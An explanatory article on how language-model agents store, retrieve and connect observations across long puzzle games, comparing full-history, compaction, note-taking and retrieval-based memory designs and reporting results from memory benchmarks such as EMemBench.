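# How language-model agents recall observations and connect clues when solving multi-step puzzles

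## What does an agent have to remember to solve a puzzle in many steps?

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. A language-model agent is a language model running in a loop. At each step, it reads an observation from an environment, chooses an action, and receives the next observation. In a text adventure, a computer game played by typing commands, the action might be "take lantern" and the next observation a sentence about the lantern. An episode is one continuous attempt, from the start of the game to its end or to a step limit. Episodes in puzzle games can run to hundreds or thousands of steps, and a fact the agent meets early on may not be useful until very late. The agent must then still have access to the fact and recognize that it is now useful.

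### The loop and the harness

The model keeps no record of the episode between one step and the next. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, explains that the programming interface is stateless: Claude cannot see earlier turns unless the surrounding software sends them again. That software is the harness, which comprises the loop, the tools, the prompts and the memory. To speak of an agent "remembering" at step 240 what it saw at step 20 is therefore, in most systems, to speak of text that the harness put in front of the model at step 240. (A few experimental agents retrain the model during play, so that some of the past ends up in the model itself.)

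The simplest harness gives the model the full history of observations, reasoning and actions at every turn. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests models this way for up to 500 turns. Late in an episode, the history can exceed 100,000 tokens, the fragments of words in which a model reads text. A long enough episode will exceed any model's context window, the limit on how much it can read at one time. The harness then has to leave something out. It can replace older turns with a summary, which developers call compaction, let the model write notes to files and open them later, or store records elsewhere and select a few to show the model, which is called retrieval.

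### A world the agent sees in part

Researchers usually describe these games as partially observable Markov decision processes. *Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) used that description for text adventures and introduced Jericho, a program that connects software agents to them. At step t the game has a complete state sₜ, which includes the position of every object and the condition of every lock. The agent receives only an observation oₜ = Ω(sₜ), typically of the room it is in. It chooses an action aₜ, and the game moves to a new state sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ), sometimes with an element of chance.

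If the agent could see the current state sₜ, it would in principle need no memory of events, because the next state depends only on sₜ and the action. But it sees only the observation oₜ, and the same observation can call for different actions. A storeroom with a magnet on a shelf has the same description whether or not an iron key lies in a drain at the other end of the map. The agent therefore has to choose based on the history, hₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ), or on whatever the harness has kept of it. If mₜ is what the harness has kept and π is the model, the agent's rule is aₜ = π(mₜ, oₜ). Information from step 20 can affect the choice at step 240 only if it survives in m₂₄₀. The agent could go back and look again, but it would need a reason to do so.

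### Why researchers use puzzle games

*A Survey on Large Language Model-Based Game Agents* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sorts games by the main demand each kind makes on an agent. According to the survey, progress in adventure games depends on "remembering locations, items, and unresolved preconditions".

Text adventures test memory and planning without the added difficulties of seeing a screen and controlling a body, as Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentOdyssey*, a system that generates new text games. The older commercial games are also long. Phan and colleagues use 25 games from Infocom, the leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s, and one game can take a person more than 30 hours and hundreds of exact commands. Rewards are also sparse, which *EMemBench* (2026) lists among its reasons for testing memory on Jericho games. An agent that notices a key at step 20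 gets no points for it, so the game gives no signal that the key matters.

Point-and-click games bring back the visual difficulties, because the agent receives a picture of the screen and answers with mouse clicks. *FlashAdventure* (2025) uses browser games of this type that people finish within an hour or two, so that an agent can attempt a whole story.

Escape rooms add uncertainty about the task. In *VisEscape* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025), the only instruction is to escape the room. In *EscapeBench*, Qian, Han and colleagues (2024) stress that the player cannot foresee the route to the exit and has to find it by trial and error. If the agent were given a list of subtasks at the start, it would have much less to remember. Without one, it has to work out which of the things it comes across are problems and which are solutions.

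Researchers often measure how far an agent gets by counting the predefined milestones, such as opening a particular door, that it reaches.

### The key in the drain

In an invented game, an agent tries a door at step 5 and finds it locked. At step 20 it looks through a grating and sees an iron key at the bottom of a drain, out of reach. After a long time in other rooms, it finds a magnet at step 240. The magnet can lift the key, and the key opens the door.

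The door is an obstacle, a problem the agent has met and not yet solved. The key is a clue, something the agent has observed that helps with a problem elsewhere. It is also an obstacle while it is out of reach. *FlashAdventure* uses the term "observation-behavior gap" for the delay between seeing a piece of information and being able to use it. The gap here is at least 220 steps for the key and 235 for the door, counted from first sight to action. The same pattern occurs in generated games. In one *AgentOdyssey* episode, a wooden dagger is on the ground from step 89, and the agent picks it up at step 169.

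Between the drain and the open door lie six steps, any of which can go wrong while the others work.

| Step | What has to happen | What the log shows if only this step fails |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The key, its material and its location enter the agent's memory at step 20 | The game's text mentions an iron key; the agent's note for that room reads "drain, nothing useful" |
| Keep | The record survives to step 240 | The key is in the notes at step 100 and missing from the summary that replaced them at step 150 |
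| Retrieve | The record comes back when the magnet turns up | The key is still in the store, but the text that the model receives at step 240 does not include it |
| Link | The model recognises that the magnet bears on the key | Key and magnet are both in front of the model, and its reasoning treats the magnet as decoration |
| Select the goal | Fetching the key becomes the current task | The model writes that the magnet could lift the key, then explores the attic for a hundred steps |
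| Act | The agent returns, raises the key and opens the door | The agent sets off for the drain and gets lost, or types a command that the game does not understand and gives up |

The door stays shut in every row, so a count of milestones shows that the agent failed but not at which step. An early failure also hides whether the agent could have done the later steps. If it never recorded the key, for example, we can't tell whether it would have connected the key to the door. One way to test this is to add the missing record to the model's input by hand and see whether the agent completes the remaining steps.

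Small weaknesses also add up. If the six steps were independent and an agent got each one right 90% of the time, it would complete the chain about 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The steps probably aren't independent, since a vague note harms both retrieval and linking, so this figure is only a rough guide to how reliable each step must be.

The rows are harder to tell apart when the harness sends the entire history. The agent then doesn't have to record or keep anything, since every observation is still in the input, and retrieval happens inside the model, which has to pick out one line among thousands. Phan and colleagues describe two failures with this setup. In *Zork I*, models wrote that they had dropped a matchbook in the Studio, when the history had it in the Atlantis Room. In *Wishbringer*, models that had climbed a cliff often could not get back down, although they only had to reverse the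 moves of the climb, which were all in the history. The matchbook error looks like a failure of retrieval. The cliff error is harder to classify, because the models may not have found the moves in the history or may have found them and failed to reverse them, and a log of only inputs and outputs can't show which happened.

### Remembering to act

The later steps in the table resemble what psychologists call prospective memory. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) defines it for agents as the ability to carry out an intention at a particular future cue or state while other activities are going on. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (Bei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four processes taken from psychology: forming the intention, retaining it, initiating it and executing it. In its example, an office assistant is told to share some slides after approval. A later conversation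 about revisions may remind the assistant of the request, but sharing the slides then would be a mistake.

The same applies to the agent's intention to get the key out of the drain. If the agent passes the drain again at step 90, it should remember the key but not waste ten turns on the grating. At step 240, in the storeroom, the intention becomes worth acting on, although nothing there mentions a drain. Once the agent has the key, it should drop the intention, or it may come back to search the empty drain.

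Bei and colleagues store each pending intention with its objective, an optional condition for acting, a mark for whether it applies once or repeatedly, and pointers to the observations behind it. For the key, the record would contain the objective "get the key," the condition "when something can lift it," the mark "once," and a pointer to step 20. The record leaves the action open until the opportunity arrives, which a puzzle requires because at step 20 the agent can't know that the answer will be a magnet. Many of their assistants' intentions begin with a user's request, which gives them an advantage over an escape-room player that has to come up with its own.

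### Two directions of linking

Ron Gilbert, who designed the adventure game *Maniac Mansion*, wrote in *Why Adventure Games Suck* (1990) that the player should find a problem, such as a crevice, before finding its solution, such as a rope. He called the opposite order a "backwards puzzle" and disliked it more than anything else in the genre, though he admitted to having made several. He was concerned with the player's enjoyment, but the order also changes what a solver has to remember.

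In the example, the agent meets the obstacle first and has to recall it when it later finds a useful object. The magnet should remind it of the key in the drain, as the key should earlier have reminded it of the door. The agent can prepare for this at step 20, when it already knows what it lacks. According to *Opportunism in Memory*, an article on human psychology, people prepare by storing a pending goal together with features of the world that would signal a chance to achieve it. Seeing such a feature later is enough to bring the goal to mind. The best features are necessary to the goal, distinctive, and easy to spot. By that standard, "key in drain, need a hook" is a poor note because it prepares the agent only for a hook, and the agent may well overlook the magnet. "Need a tool" matches nearly everything in the game. A better note is "Iron key in drain, need something that reaches down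 or attracts iron", which would come to mind when the agent finds the magnet.

If the order is reversed, so that the agent picks up the magnet at step 20 and reaches the drain at step 240, it has to recall an old object when it meets a new obstacle. Games often help by listing what the player is carrying; in *AgentOdyssey*, every observation includes the objects in hand. Adventure games seldom list the locks a player has failed to open, so an agent needs its own record of obstacles more than it needs a record of its possessions. The game's list doesn't help if the agent saw no use for the magnet and left it on its shelf, because the agent must then recall both the object and the room. Gilbert objected most strongly to games in which a player who leaves an object behind can't go back for it.

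Qian and colleagues built an agent for their escape rooms that compares tasks and tools in both directions. When the agent finds a new task, the harness prompts the model to check whether any tool already collected might solve it. When the agent collects a new tool, the harness prompts the model to check it against the open tasks and look for ways to combine it with other tools. The agent therefore doesn't have to start these comparisons on its own. A separate component keeps the list of open tasks, with each task's target and the actions that have already failed.

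### What happened, and what is true in general

The link between magnet and key also draws on a fact that appears nowhere in the game's text: magnets attract iron. The psychologist Endel Tulving first proposed the distinction at work here, as *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) recounts. Episodic memory concerns events in which a person took part. Semantic memory concerns facts, such as the capital of France. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) carries the distinction over to agents with the example that water boils at 100°C, which holds no matter when or where anyone learned it. The behaviour of magnets is a fact of the same kind. A language model has it from training, in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This is pretrained knowledge, and as *REMem* (2026) points out, it lacks grounding in specific experiences. Physics textbooks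 do not reveal that there is a key in this drain. (A published walkthrough of the game would, and a model may have read one.)

*Position* (Pink, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which argues for giving agents episodic memory, lists five properties that distinguish this kind of memory: it lasts, the agent can reason about it explicitly, it forms after a single exposure, it concerns a specific instance, and it includes when, where and why that instance occurred. Remembering the key requires all five, since the agent sees it once, in one drain, and has to find that drain again more than 200 steps later. A memory with these properties may be stored in the context window, for as long as there is room, or outside the model.

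The agent in the example relies on both kinds of memory. With only pretrained knowledge, it could explain magnetism at step 240 but would not know that anything needed lifting. If it had a perfect record of the episode but no knowledge of magnets, it would remember the key, the drain and the grey metal bar without seeing how they were connected. It could still succeed by trying every object on every obstacle, but 30 objects and 20 obstacles make 600 pairs, and it would also have to walk between them.

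Pretrained knowledge can also mislead an agent, because escape-room designers like unusual solutions. In one of Qian and colleagues' games, the player uses soap to loosen a rusty zip, although a model's training text will mostly associate soap with washing. In another, the player grinds chalk to powder to reveal a fingerprint.

The agent needs general knowledge well before it needs the magnet. Hausknecht and colleagues describe a human player who meets a locked chest, understands at once that some key must open it, and makes a mental note to come back, perhaps marking the place on a map. The player does this because of what they already know about chests. Similarly, the agent at step 20 has no evidence from the game that the thing in the drain will matter. Its best reason to record it is that keys open doors, and it tried a locked door fifteen steps earlier.

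## How do agents store and look up what they have seen?

A harness can preserve the agent's observation of the key in the drain from step 20 to step 240 by sending the model the whole history, compacting that history, letting the agent keep notes, or searching stored records. These methods differ in what they lose and in what makes an old observation reappear, and many systems combine several of them.

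### The whole history, read by attention

If the harness sends everything, the drain is still in the input at step 240, word for word. The model gets at it through attention, the operation by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. For every token, the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, each of them a list of numbers. (These keys have nothing to do with locks.) To process the current token, it compares that token's query with the key of each earlier token j and gives that token the weight

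wⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ/√d) / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

where q·kⱼ is the dot product, found by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results, and d is the length of the vectors. The model then adds up the value vectors in proportion to the weights. It runs many such comparisons side by side in each of its layers. Training shapes the vectors, so "magnet" can draw on "iron" from hundreds of turns earlier, and nobody has to start a search.

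Attention weights sum to 1, so each token's share tends to shrink as the history grows. Suppose "iron" gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token. It gets half of the total weight among 1,000 ordinary tokens, but only about 1% among 100,000. Real models have many attention heads, and some can be far more selective than this, but this example shows why a longer history can make recall worse even when the harness has deleted nothing.

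Cost is often the more immediate problem. *Letting Claude Play Text Adventures* describes how a programmer connected Claude models to *Anchorhead*, a horror game that takes hundreds of turns to win. The programmer expected the model to lose track of the map and its goals as the history grew. Instead the money ran out, because by about turn 350 each request contained over 40,000 tokens. The history grew by roughly 115 tokens per turn, and the harness sends all the earlier turns again each time, so the total number of tokens sent grows with the square of the number of turns, reaching around 7 million by turn 350. Caching lowers the cost, because Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for input it has stored from an earlier request.

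### Do models still miss facts that share no words with the question?

A description of a magnet and a description of an iron key may have no words in common, so simple tests of finding a matching phrase are a poor measure of whether an agent can connect them. The NoLiMa test (short for "no literal matching") is more relevant. The model has to answer a question about one sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text, and the question is worded differently from the sentence. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the model reads that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House and is asked which character has been to Dresden. It has to know that the opera house is in Dresden, much as the agent has to know that magnets attract iron.

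Small models do badly on NoLiMa, especially with long texts. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B answers 36.7% of the questions correctly with about 4,000 tokens of text and 17.2% with 32,000, while Qwen3-4B drops from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering task over the same range, both models lose only about ten points, from around 86% to around 76%. Using the question to adjust how the model encodes word positions raises Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score to 56.5% at the short length and 29.1% at the long one, so part of the weakness comes from how the model processes text rather than from a lack of knowledge.

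Larger models vary a great deal. Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, adapted NoLiMa to texts of 10,000 to 1 million characters and asked models to cite the lines behind their answers. One hidden line mentions that Stuart has been vegan for years. The question is who cannot eat Brandade, and another hidden line explains that Brandade is a dish of salted cod. These are the rates at which models cited each kind of line:

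| Model | Line about the person | Line about the food |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-5 | 95.1% | 98.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 78.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 20.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.6% | 21.4% |
| o3-mini | 54.9% | 88.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.1% | 29.4% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 11.8% | 6.5% |

The column about the person is more informative because a model can learn about Stuart only from the text, whereas it may have learned what Brandade is in training and so not cite the line. Even for Stuart, a missing citation doesn't prove that the model overlooked the fact, since it may have used the line without citing it.

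Shared words make the task much easier, though the example of the key in the drain has none. In another of their tests, the text includes one line in which Himalaya Inc. launches FitBand and another that places Himalaya Inc. in Mumbai. The question is which wearable came from a company in Mumbai. The company's name connects the two lines, and "Mumbai" connects one of them to the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash answered at least 98% of such questions correctly at every length up to a million characters.

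The wording of the request also affects how much a model finds. On the harder NoLiMa texts of 300,000 to 900,000 characters, asking for citations as well as an answer raised the accuracy of the Claude Sonnet and Gemini models by 9 to 19 points, but didn't improve GPT-OSS-120B's. The models that improved could evidently find more than they did when asked only for an answer. Banerjee and colleagues also planted false facts in the texts, such as falafel containing minced lamb. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash mostly followed the text, while the Sonnet models and GPT-4.1 did much worse. Agents also need to follow the text over what they already know in an adventure game whose objects behave oddly.

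*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that accuracy falls as the input gets longer even when the model retrieves the right evidence.

The best models, then, rarely miss a single unmatched fact when asked for it, while weaker ones often do. In all of these tests, though, the model is given the question. When the agent in the storeroom sees a magnet on a shelf, it has to consider what the magnet might lift without being asked.

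### Compaction

Compaction usually starts when the history nears the limit of the context window. The model writes a summary that replaces the history, and the agent can no longer read the original text unless the harness saved it in a log that the agent can open.

The model has to choose what to keep before it is clear what will matter. If compaction happens at step 150, the magnet is still 90 steps away. A locked door is obviously an unsolved problem, but a key that the agent couldn't reach may look like scenery. A summary can also record an event correctly but omit the useful detail. "Searched the drain, could not reach the object" leaves out the word "iron", which would connect the object to the magnet. Each new summary condenses the last one, so details can be lost at every compaction.

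Anthropic reports that its models have become better over several releases at choosing what to keep. How much this improves results depends on the model and the task.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *HIAGENT*, tied the summaries to the agent's subgoals rather than to the length of the history. HiAgent has the model state a subgoal before it acts. While the subgoal is open, the harness keeps every action and observation in full. When the model judges the subgoal finished, the harness replaces that stretch with a one-line summary and a verdict on whether the agent succeeded. With gᵢ for subgoals, sᵢ for their summaries, and a and o for actions and observations, the model reads

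mₜ = (g₀, s₀, g₁, s₁, …, gₙ, aₙ₀, oₙ₁, …)

so that only the current subgoal gₙ appears in detail. If the model wants the details of an earlier subgoal, it can call a function that puts the full record back.

The tests used GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of task, including the Jericho text games. The method completed 42% of tasks overall, compared with 21% when the input contained the full history, and its input was 35% shorter. In Jericho, it completed 10%, compared with 5%. Removing the function for reopening old subgoals lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points. Each episode had at most 30 steps, so the tests don't show whether the method works across a gap of 220 steps.

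HiAgent's summaries can also leave out clues, because its instructions tell the model to summarize the observations "related to the subgoal". If the agent came across the drain while looking for a lamp, a summary that followed those instructions would report whether it found a lamp but might not mention the drain. The full record would still be stored under the lamp subgoal, but the agent would have to guess that its search for a lamp had turned up something made of iron.

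### Notes and memory folders

An agent can also decide what to write down. The harness gives it a tool for adding, changing and deleting text, and the text remains after the history is gone. If the agent sees a reason to make a note about the drain, it can do so at step 20, while the full description is still in view, instead of reconstructing it during compaction at step 150.

In the *Anchorhead* experiment, the second version of the harness showed Claude the last five turns and a list of its own notes. Requests reached only about 10,000 tokens by turn 500, but Claude wandered around the town in circles and wrote redundant notes. In a shorter game, it got stuck on a garden well that was a red herring, and kept trying to tie a rope to it and climb down. Five turns of history were too few to show how long it had been stuck, and Claude noticed only when it saw that its latest 20 or so notes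 were all about the well. It never deleted a note, although it had a tool for it.

A list of facts leaves out the course of events, including how often the agent has already tried something, so an agent that works from notes has to record its failures as deliberately as its discoveries. The programmer suggested splitting the jumbled facts into separate lists, one for tasks and another for places and their connections.

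The quality of notes depends heavily on the model. Anthropic gives the example of Claude playing Pokémon with a memory folder, a set of files that the model writes and later reads. After 14,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was still in the second town and had 31 files, including two near-duplicates about caterpillar Pokémon. It had mostly copied down what characters told it. At the same point, Claude Opus 4.6 had 10 files sorted into directories, including one of lessons from its own failures. These lessons included the limit on how many items the bag can hold and the coordinates of a wall it had confirmed was solid along its whole length. Opus 4.6 is also a far stronger player in other ways, so the notes alone don't explain its progress.

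When notes are in a folder instead of a list in the input, the agent must choose to open the right file. Anthropic's harnesses handle a similar problem for skills, which are stored instructions for particular kinds of work. They keep a short description of each skill in the input, and the model opens the full text when a task requires it. An index of notes could work the same way, provided that the line for the drain mentions the key.

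### Searching by similarity

To choose which stored records to show the model, most systems use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a piece of text. A trained model produces it, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The usual measure of this is cosine similarity. For two embeddings a and b,

cos(a, b) = (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

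where |a| is the length of a as an arrow in space. The result is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The harness embeds each record when it stores it. To search, it embeds a query, computes the cosine between the query and every record, and gives the model the k records with the highest values. Ten is a common choice for k.

*Generative Agents* (2023), which filled a simulated village with characters run by a language model, combined similarity with two other measures. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use this rule:

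score = α₁ · recency + α₂ · importance + α₃ · relevance

Recency is 0.995 raised to the number of game hours since the system last retrieved the record, so it halves about every 138 hours. Importance is a whole number from 1 to 10 that the language model assigns when the record is new. The prompt describes 1 as mundane, like brushing one's teeth, and 10 as extremely poignant, like a break-up. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the record and the current situation. The system rescales each measure so that the lowest value among all the records becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, then adds the three with equal weight (every α is 1). The model receives as many of the highest-scoring records as fit in its context window.

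In this example, the agent finds the magnet at step 240. Its memory holds four records, the query is "A storeroom. There is a magnet on the shelf", and one step counts as one game hour. The importance ratings and cosines are invented. Each cell shows the raw value followed by the rescaled one.

| Record | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 200: a lobster-shaped magnet holds a menu to the fridge | 0.82 → 0.79 | 2 → 0.20 | 0.71 → 1.00 | 1.99 |
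| Step 230: a pantry with jars on the shelves | 0.95 → 1.00 | 1 → 0.00 | 0.48 → 0.51 | 1.51 |
| Step 20: an iron key at the bottom of a drain, out of reach | 0.33 → 0.04 | 6 → 1.00 | 0.32 → 0.17 | 1.21 |
| Step 5: the north door is locked | 0.31 → 0.00 | 5 → 0.80 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.80 |

If the harness returns two records, the model reads about a fridge magnet and some jars, but not the key, which ranks third despite having the highest importance rating. The fridge magnet scores high on similarity because it is another magnet, but the agent needs something that a magnet can act on. Recency scoring makes the problem worse because it lowers the scores of clues that go unused the longest. Retrieving the fridge magnet also resets its recency score, while the key's score keeps falling.

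A better query would fix this. With "What iron object have I seen but not been able to reach?", the cosines might be 0.80 for the key, 0.45 for the fridge magnet, 0.35 for the door and 0.20 for the pantry. The key then scores 2.04 and the fridge magnet 1.41. But an agent that can write this query has already worked out most of the answer.

Measurements on real text give similar results. Banerjee and colleagues divided 609 news articles into 6,296 passages and searched them for 2,255 questions, most of which draw on facts from several articles. The ten best matches contained at least one needed fact for 82% of the questions, but all the needed facts for only 19%. In the texts about vegans and Brandade, a search had to return 920 lines, more than a fifth of the text, to recover both hidden sentences from a million characters.

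Raising k, the number of records retrieved, can also lower accuracy. *UNREAL* (2026) compared two kinds of filler on NoLiMa, always with the right passage present. Passages retrieved by a search lowered the score more than the same number of random passages, and the difference grew as more were added. A puzzle agent that retrieves fifty records about magnets and shelves may therefore overlook the one it needs, even when it is among them.

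Records also lose context when they are stored separately. Banerjee and colleagues asked questions about scientific papers that identified the paper only by an author's name or a few words of its title. Paragraphs stored separately often don't show which paper they belong to. Five leading models did better when they read all eleven candidate papers than when they received only the three best-matching paragraphs. With the paragraphs alone, they declared 24–40% of answerable questions unanswerable, compared with 13–18% when they read everything. An agent's record that reads "iron key, out of reach" has the same problem if it doesn't name the room. These errors suggest that an agent may also take an unhelpful search result as a sign that there is nothing to find.

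### How Mem0, LangMem and A-MEM write and connect records

*EMemBench* tests three ready-made, embedding-based memory systems in text games. Mem0 and LangMem grew out of work on conversational assistants, and the third, A-MEM, was also evaluated on conversations. The three systems differ mostly in how they handle new records.

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system that works in two stages. First, a language model reads the latest pair of messages, together with a running summary and the ten messages before them, and extracts facts worth keeping. Then the system finds the ten stored memories most similar to each new fact and asks the model whether to add the fact, use it to extend an existing memory, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing. The aim is a tidy store without duplicates, so that the system doesn't, for example, suggest chicken to a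 user who has mentioned being vegetarian. A variant stores the facts as a graph.

Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) reports that updating memories sometimes erased key information from the original fact, and deleting them sometimes removed information that would matter later. Since April 2026, the system has only added memories. It stores a changed fact alongside the old one, and Mem0's documentation warns developers that the number of memories will keep growing. This is probably the safer choice for puzzles. If the agent pulls at the grating at step 90 and fails, the new record can't overwrite the earlier one that mentions iron.

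The new version also searches in three ways at once and merges the rankings. It compares embeddings, matches keywords, and matches entities (names, quoted text and compound noun phrases). This helps when the query and the record mention the same thing, but does little for the magnet and the key, which are different things that happen to interact. Mem0 also acknowledges that in histories of 10 million tokens, similar memories can crowd out the right one.

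LangMem, a software library from the company LangChain, leaves more of the choices to the developer. LangChain's *Background Quickstart Guide* describes two ways to write memories. The agent can save them with a tool while it works, or a separate process can extract them from the conversation in the background. Background extraction suits clues that the agent doesn't recognize as useful, although the extracting model then has to recognize them. In an example from LangChain's *LangMem SDK for agent long-term memory*, the system is first told that Alice manages a team and mentors Bob, and later that Bob now leads the team. It ends up storing both statements. A game memory that contains both "the north door is locked" and "the north door is open" needs step numbers to show which is current.

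*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) does more processing on each record. It is based on the Zettelkasten, a method of keeping short notes on cards that refer to one another. Each note contains the original text, the time, keywords, tags, a description of the context, an embedding of all this text, and links to other notes. A language model writes the keywords, tags and description. When a note arrives, the system finds its nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and shows them to the model, which decides which ones to link. The model can also rewrite the neighbours' keywords, tags and descriptions based on the new note. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found two model calls per new note in the released code, one to describe the note and one to handle both linking and rewriting. Lookup uses a similarity search and then follows the links, without calling the model.

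This design could solve the example in two ways. At step 20, the model might tag the key "metal" or "needs retrieving", which would move its embedding closer to the magnet's. Or, when the magnet's note is added at step 240, the key's note might be among its neighbours, and the model would link the two using information about magnetism from its training. Xu and colleagues argue that the model can find causal connections that embeddings miss, but it can do so only among the notes that the embeddings have already selected. In a store of several hundred notes, with many about shelves, storerooms and other magnets, the key's note may never be selected, so the model would have no chance to link it to the magnet.

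### What makes a record come back

A stored clue helps only if something returns it to the model at the right moment.

| Design | What puts an old observation in front of the model |
|---|---|
| Full history | The harness sends it at every step |
| Compaction | The harness sends the summary at every step; the original doesn't return |
| HiAgent | The harness sends the summaries at every step; the model calls for a full record |
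| List of notes in the input | The harness sends the notes at every step |
| Memory folder | The model opens a file |
| Generative Agents | The harness searches by a fixed rule, with the current situation as the query |
| A-MEM | The harness searches at each interaction, with text from that interaction as the query |
| Mem0 | The application or the agent sends a query |
| LangMem | The model uses a search tool, or the harness inserts records by a rule that the developer sets |

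According to the official PyPI page for the software package *LangMem*, an agent with the search tool "knows when to search past interactions". In the page's example, a user asks about their own lighting preferences, and the agent can tell from the question both that it should search and what to search for.

A puzzle often gives no such prompt. To search for the key, the agent must first suspect that something it saw earlier bears on the magnet, and prompting that suspicion was most of what the memory was for. If the agent takes the magnet for decoration, it sends no query and never retrieves the record, so better embeddings, better ranking or a larger store would not help.

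The problem is less severe when the agent finds the obstacle after the object that solves it. An agent that meets a locked door has an obvious query, "Have I seen a key?", and the record of the drain contains the word "key". Search on request works less well when the agent has just picked up a tool, because it can't tell from the tool alone what to search for.

If the harness searches automatically at every step, the agent doesn't have to ask, but the harness has to build the query from whatever is on the screen, which is how the fridge magnet came first in the example. If the full history is in the input, the agent avoids both problems in principle, because attention compares the magnet with everything that came before. *EMemBench* describes explicit memory as an additional bottleneck for facts that a strong model could have recalled directly from its input.

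The model can also write queries on a schedule, as it does in the reflection step of *Generative Agents*. Whenever the importance ratings of recent events add up to more than 150, the system shows the model its 100 latest records and asks for the three most salient questions it could answer from them. The system then searches the memory with those questions and stores the model's conclusions as new records. The characters in the village reflected two or three times a day, and their questions were about people and relationships, such as what a character was passionate about. A puzzle harness would instead need to prompt the model for questions about unsolved problems whenever the agent finds something new, which would take an extra model call each time.

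## Can agents answer questions about their own past?

One way to test an agent's memory separately from its ability to play is to stop the game and ask it questions. For example, asking "Where did you see a key?" shows whether the agent can still recall the one in the drain. On such quizzes from 2026, models released in 2025 answer roughly half the questions correctly, and add-on memory systems often leave the score unchanged or lower it.

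### A quiz made from the agent's own game

In *EMemBench*, an agent plays a game for up to 200 steps, a program writes questions from the log of that episode, and the same agent answers them. The games are 15 text adventures that run on Jericho and a survival game called Crafter, in which the player gathers wood, makes tools and fights off monsters on a map that it sees one patch at a time. The program computes the correct answers from the game's internal state, so nobody has to write or mark them. It has 39 question templates for the text games and 37 for Crafter. It uses each template at most twice per episode and adds some unanswerable questions, for a total of about 80 questions.

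| Type | What the agent has to do | Example from a text game |
|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | Look up one fact | What did you do at step 120? |
| Multi-hop | Find one event and count on from it | Where were you three steps after you first got the lamp? |
| Induction | Count or find a pattern over many steps | How many different places did you visit? |
| Spatial | Reason about the map | Can you get from the attic to the kitchen within three moves? |
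| Temporal | Put events in order | Had you been in the cellar before you first entered the attic? |
| Logical | Work out a state from events | What were you carrying after step 80? |
| Adversarial | Notice a false premise | When did you first pick up the sword? (There was no sword.) |

The program makes an adversarial question by filling an ordinary template with something that never happened in the episode, so the correct reply is "not answerable".

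GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, answered the questions under four conditions. In one, its input included the history of its episode. In the other three, a memory system (Mem0, LangMem or A-MEM) supplied eight stored records per question. The last column gives the scores of people who had played a game themselves and could consult its log.

| Type | History | Mem0 | LangMem | A-MEM | People with the log |
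|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 76.7% | 43.4% | 42.7% | 51.4% | 80.6% |
| Multi-hop | 35.7% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 34.6% | 59.4% |
| Induction | 30.7% | 23.0% | 34.2% | 21.0% | 53.9% |
| Spatial | 34.5% | 13.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Temporal | 54.1% | 53.5% | 70.1% | 62.7% | 76.0% |
| Logical | 57.6% | 18.4% | 23.5% | 63.2% | 47.4% |
| Adversarial | 46.9% | 92.1% | 87.9% | 73.5% | 74.3% |
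| Overall | 49.7% | 36.3% | 48.8% | 49.9% | 65.6% |

When given the history, GPT-5.1 was nearly as good as people at looking up a single fact, but its score halved when it had to find an event and then count from there. The temporal scores overstate ability because three of the five temporal templates have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score about 30%.

Mem0 did worst on multi-hop questions, probably because searching by meaning is a poor way to find a step by its position in the sequence. For example, the record of what happened three steps after an event involving a lamp may have nothing to do with the lamp.

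A-MEM helped two open-weight models more than it helped GPT-5.1. It raised Qwen2.5-32B's overall score from 40.8% to 51.4% and Qwen3-32B's from 44.9% to 51.9%. With A-MEM, all three models scored within two points of each other.

Some of the errors would matter in a puzzle. In one text game, an agent that had visited 25 places counted 18, because it left some out and merged others with similar names. In Crafter, an agent answered that it had successfully collected wood 20 times instead of 5, because it counted every swing at a tree. An agent that made the same mistake with a locked door would remember opening it when it had only tried to.

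### Do memory systems get credit for finding nothing?

The memory systems score best on the adversarial questions. When given its history, GPT-5.1 accepted the false premise more than half the time, whereas with Mem0 it got 92.1% of these questions right. But a system that replied "not answerable" to every question would score 100%, and a search that finds nothing useful makes the model more likely to give that reply.

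In one published error, the search failed to retrieve the steps needed to answer the question. The question was what the agent did two steps after its own reasoning first contained the word "out". The word first appeared at step 79, and two steps later the agent went north. The model answered "Not answerable", explaining that it had only selected snippets to go on.

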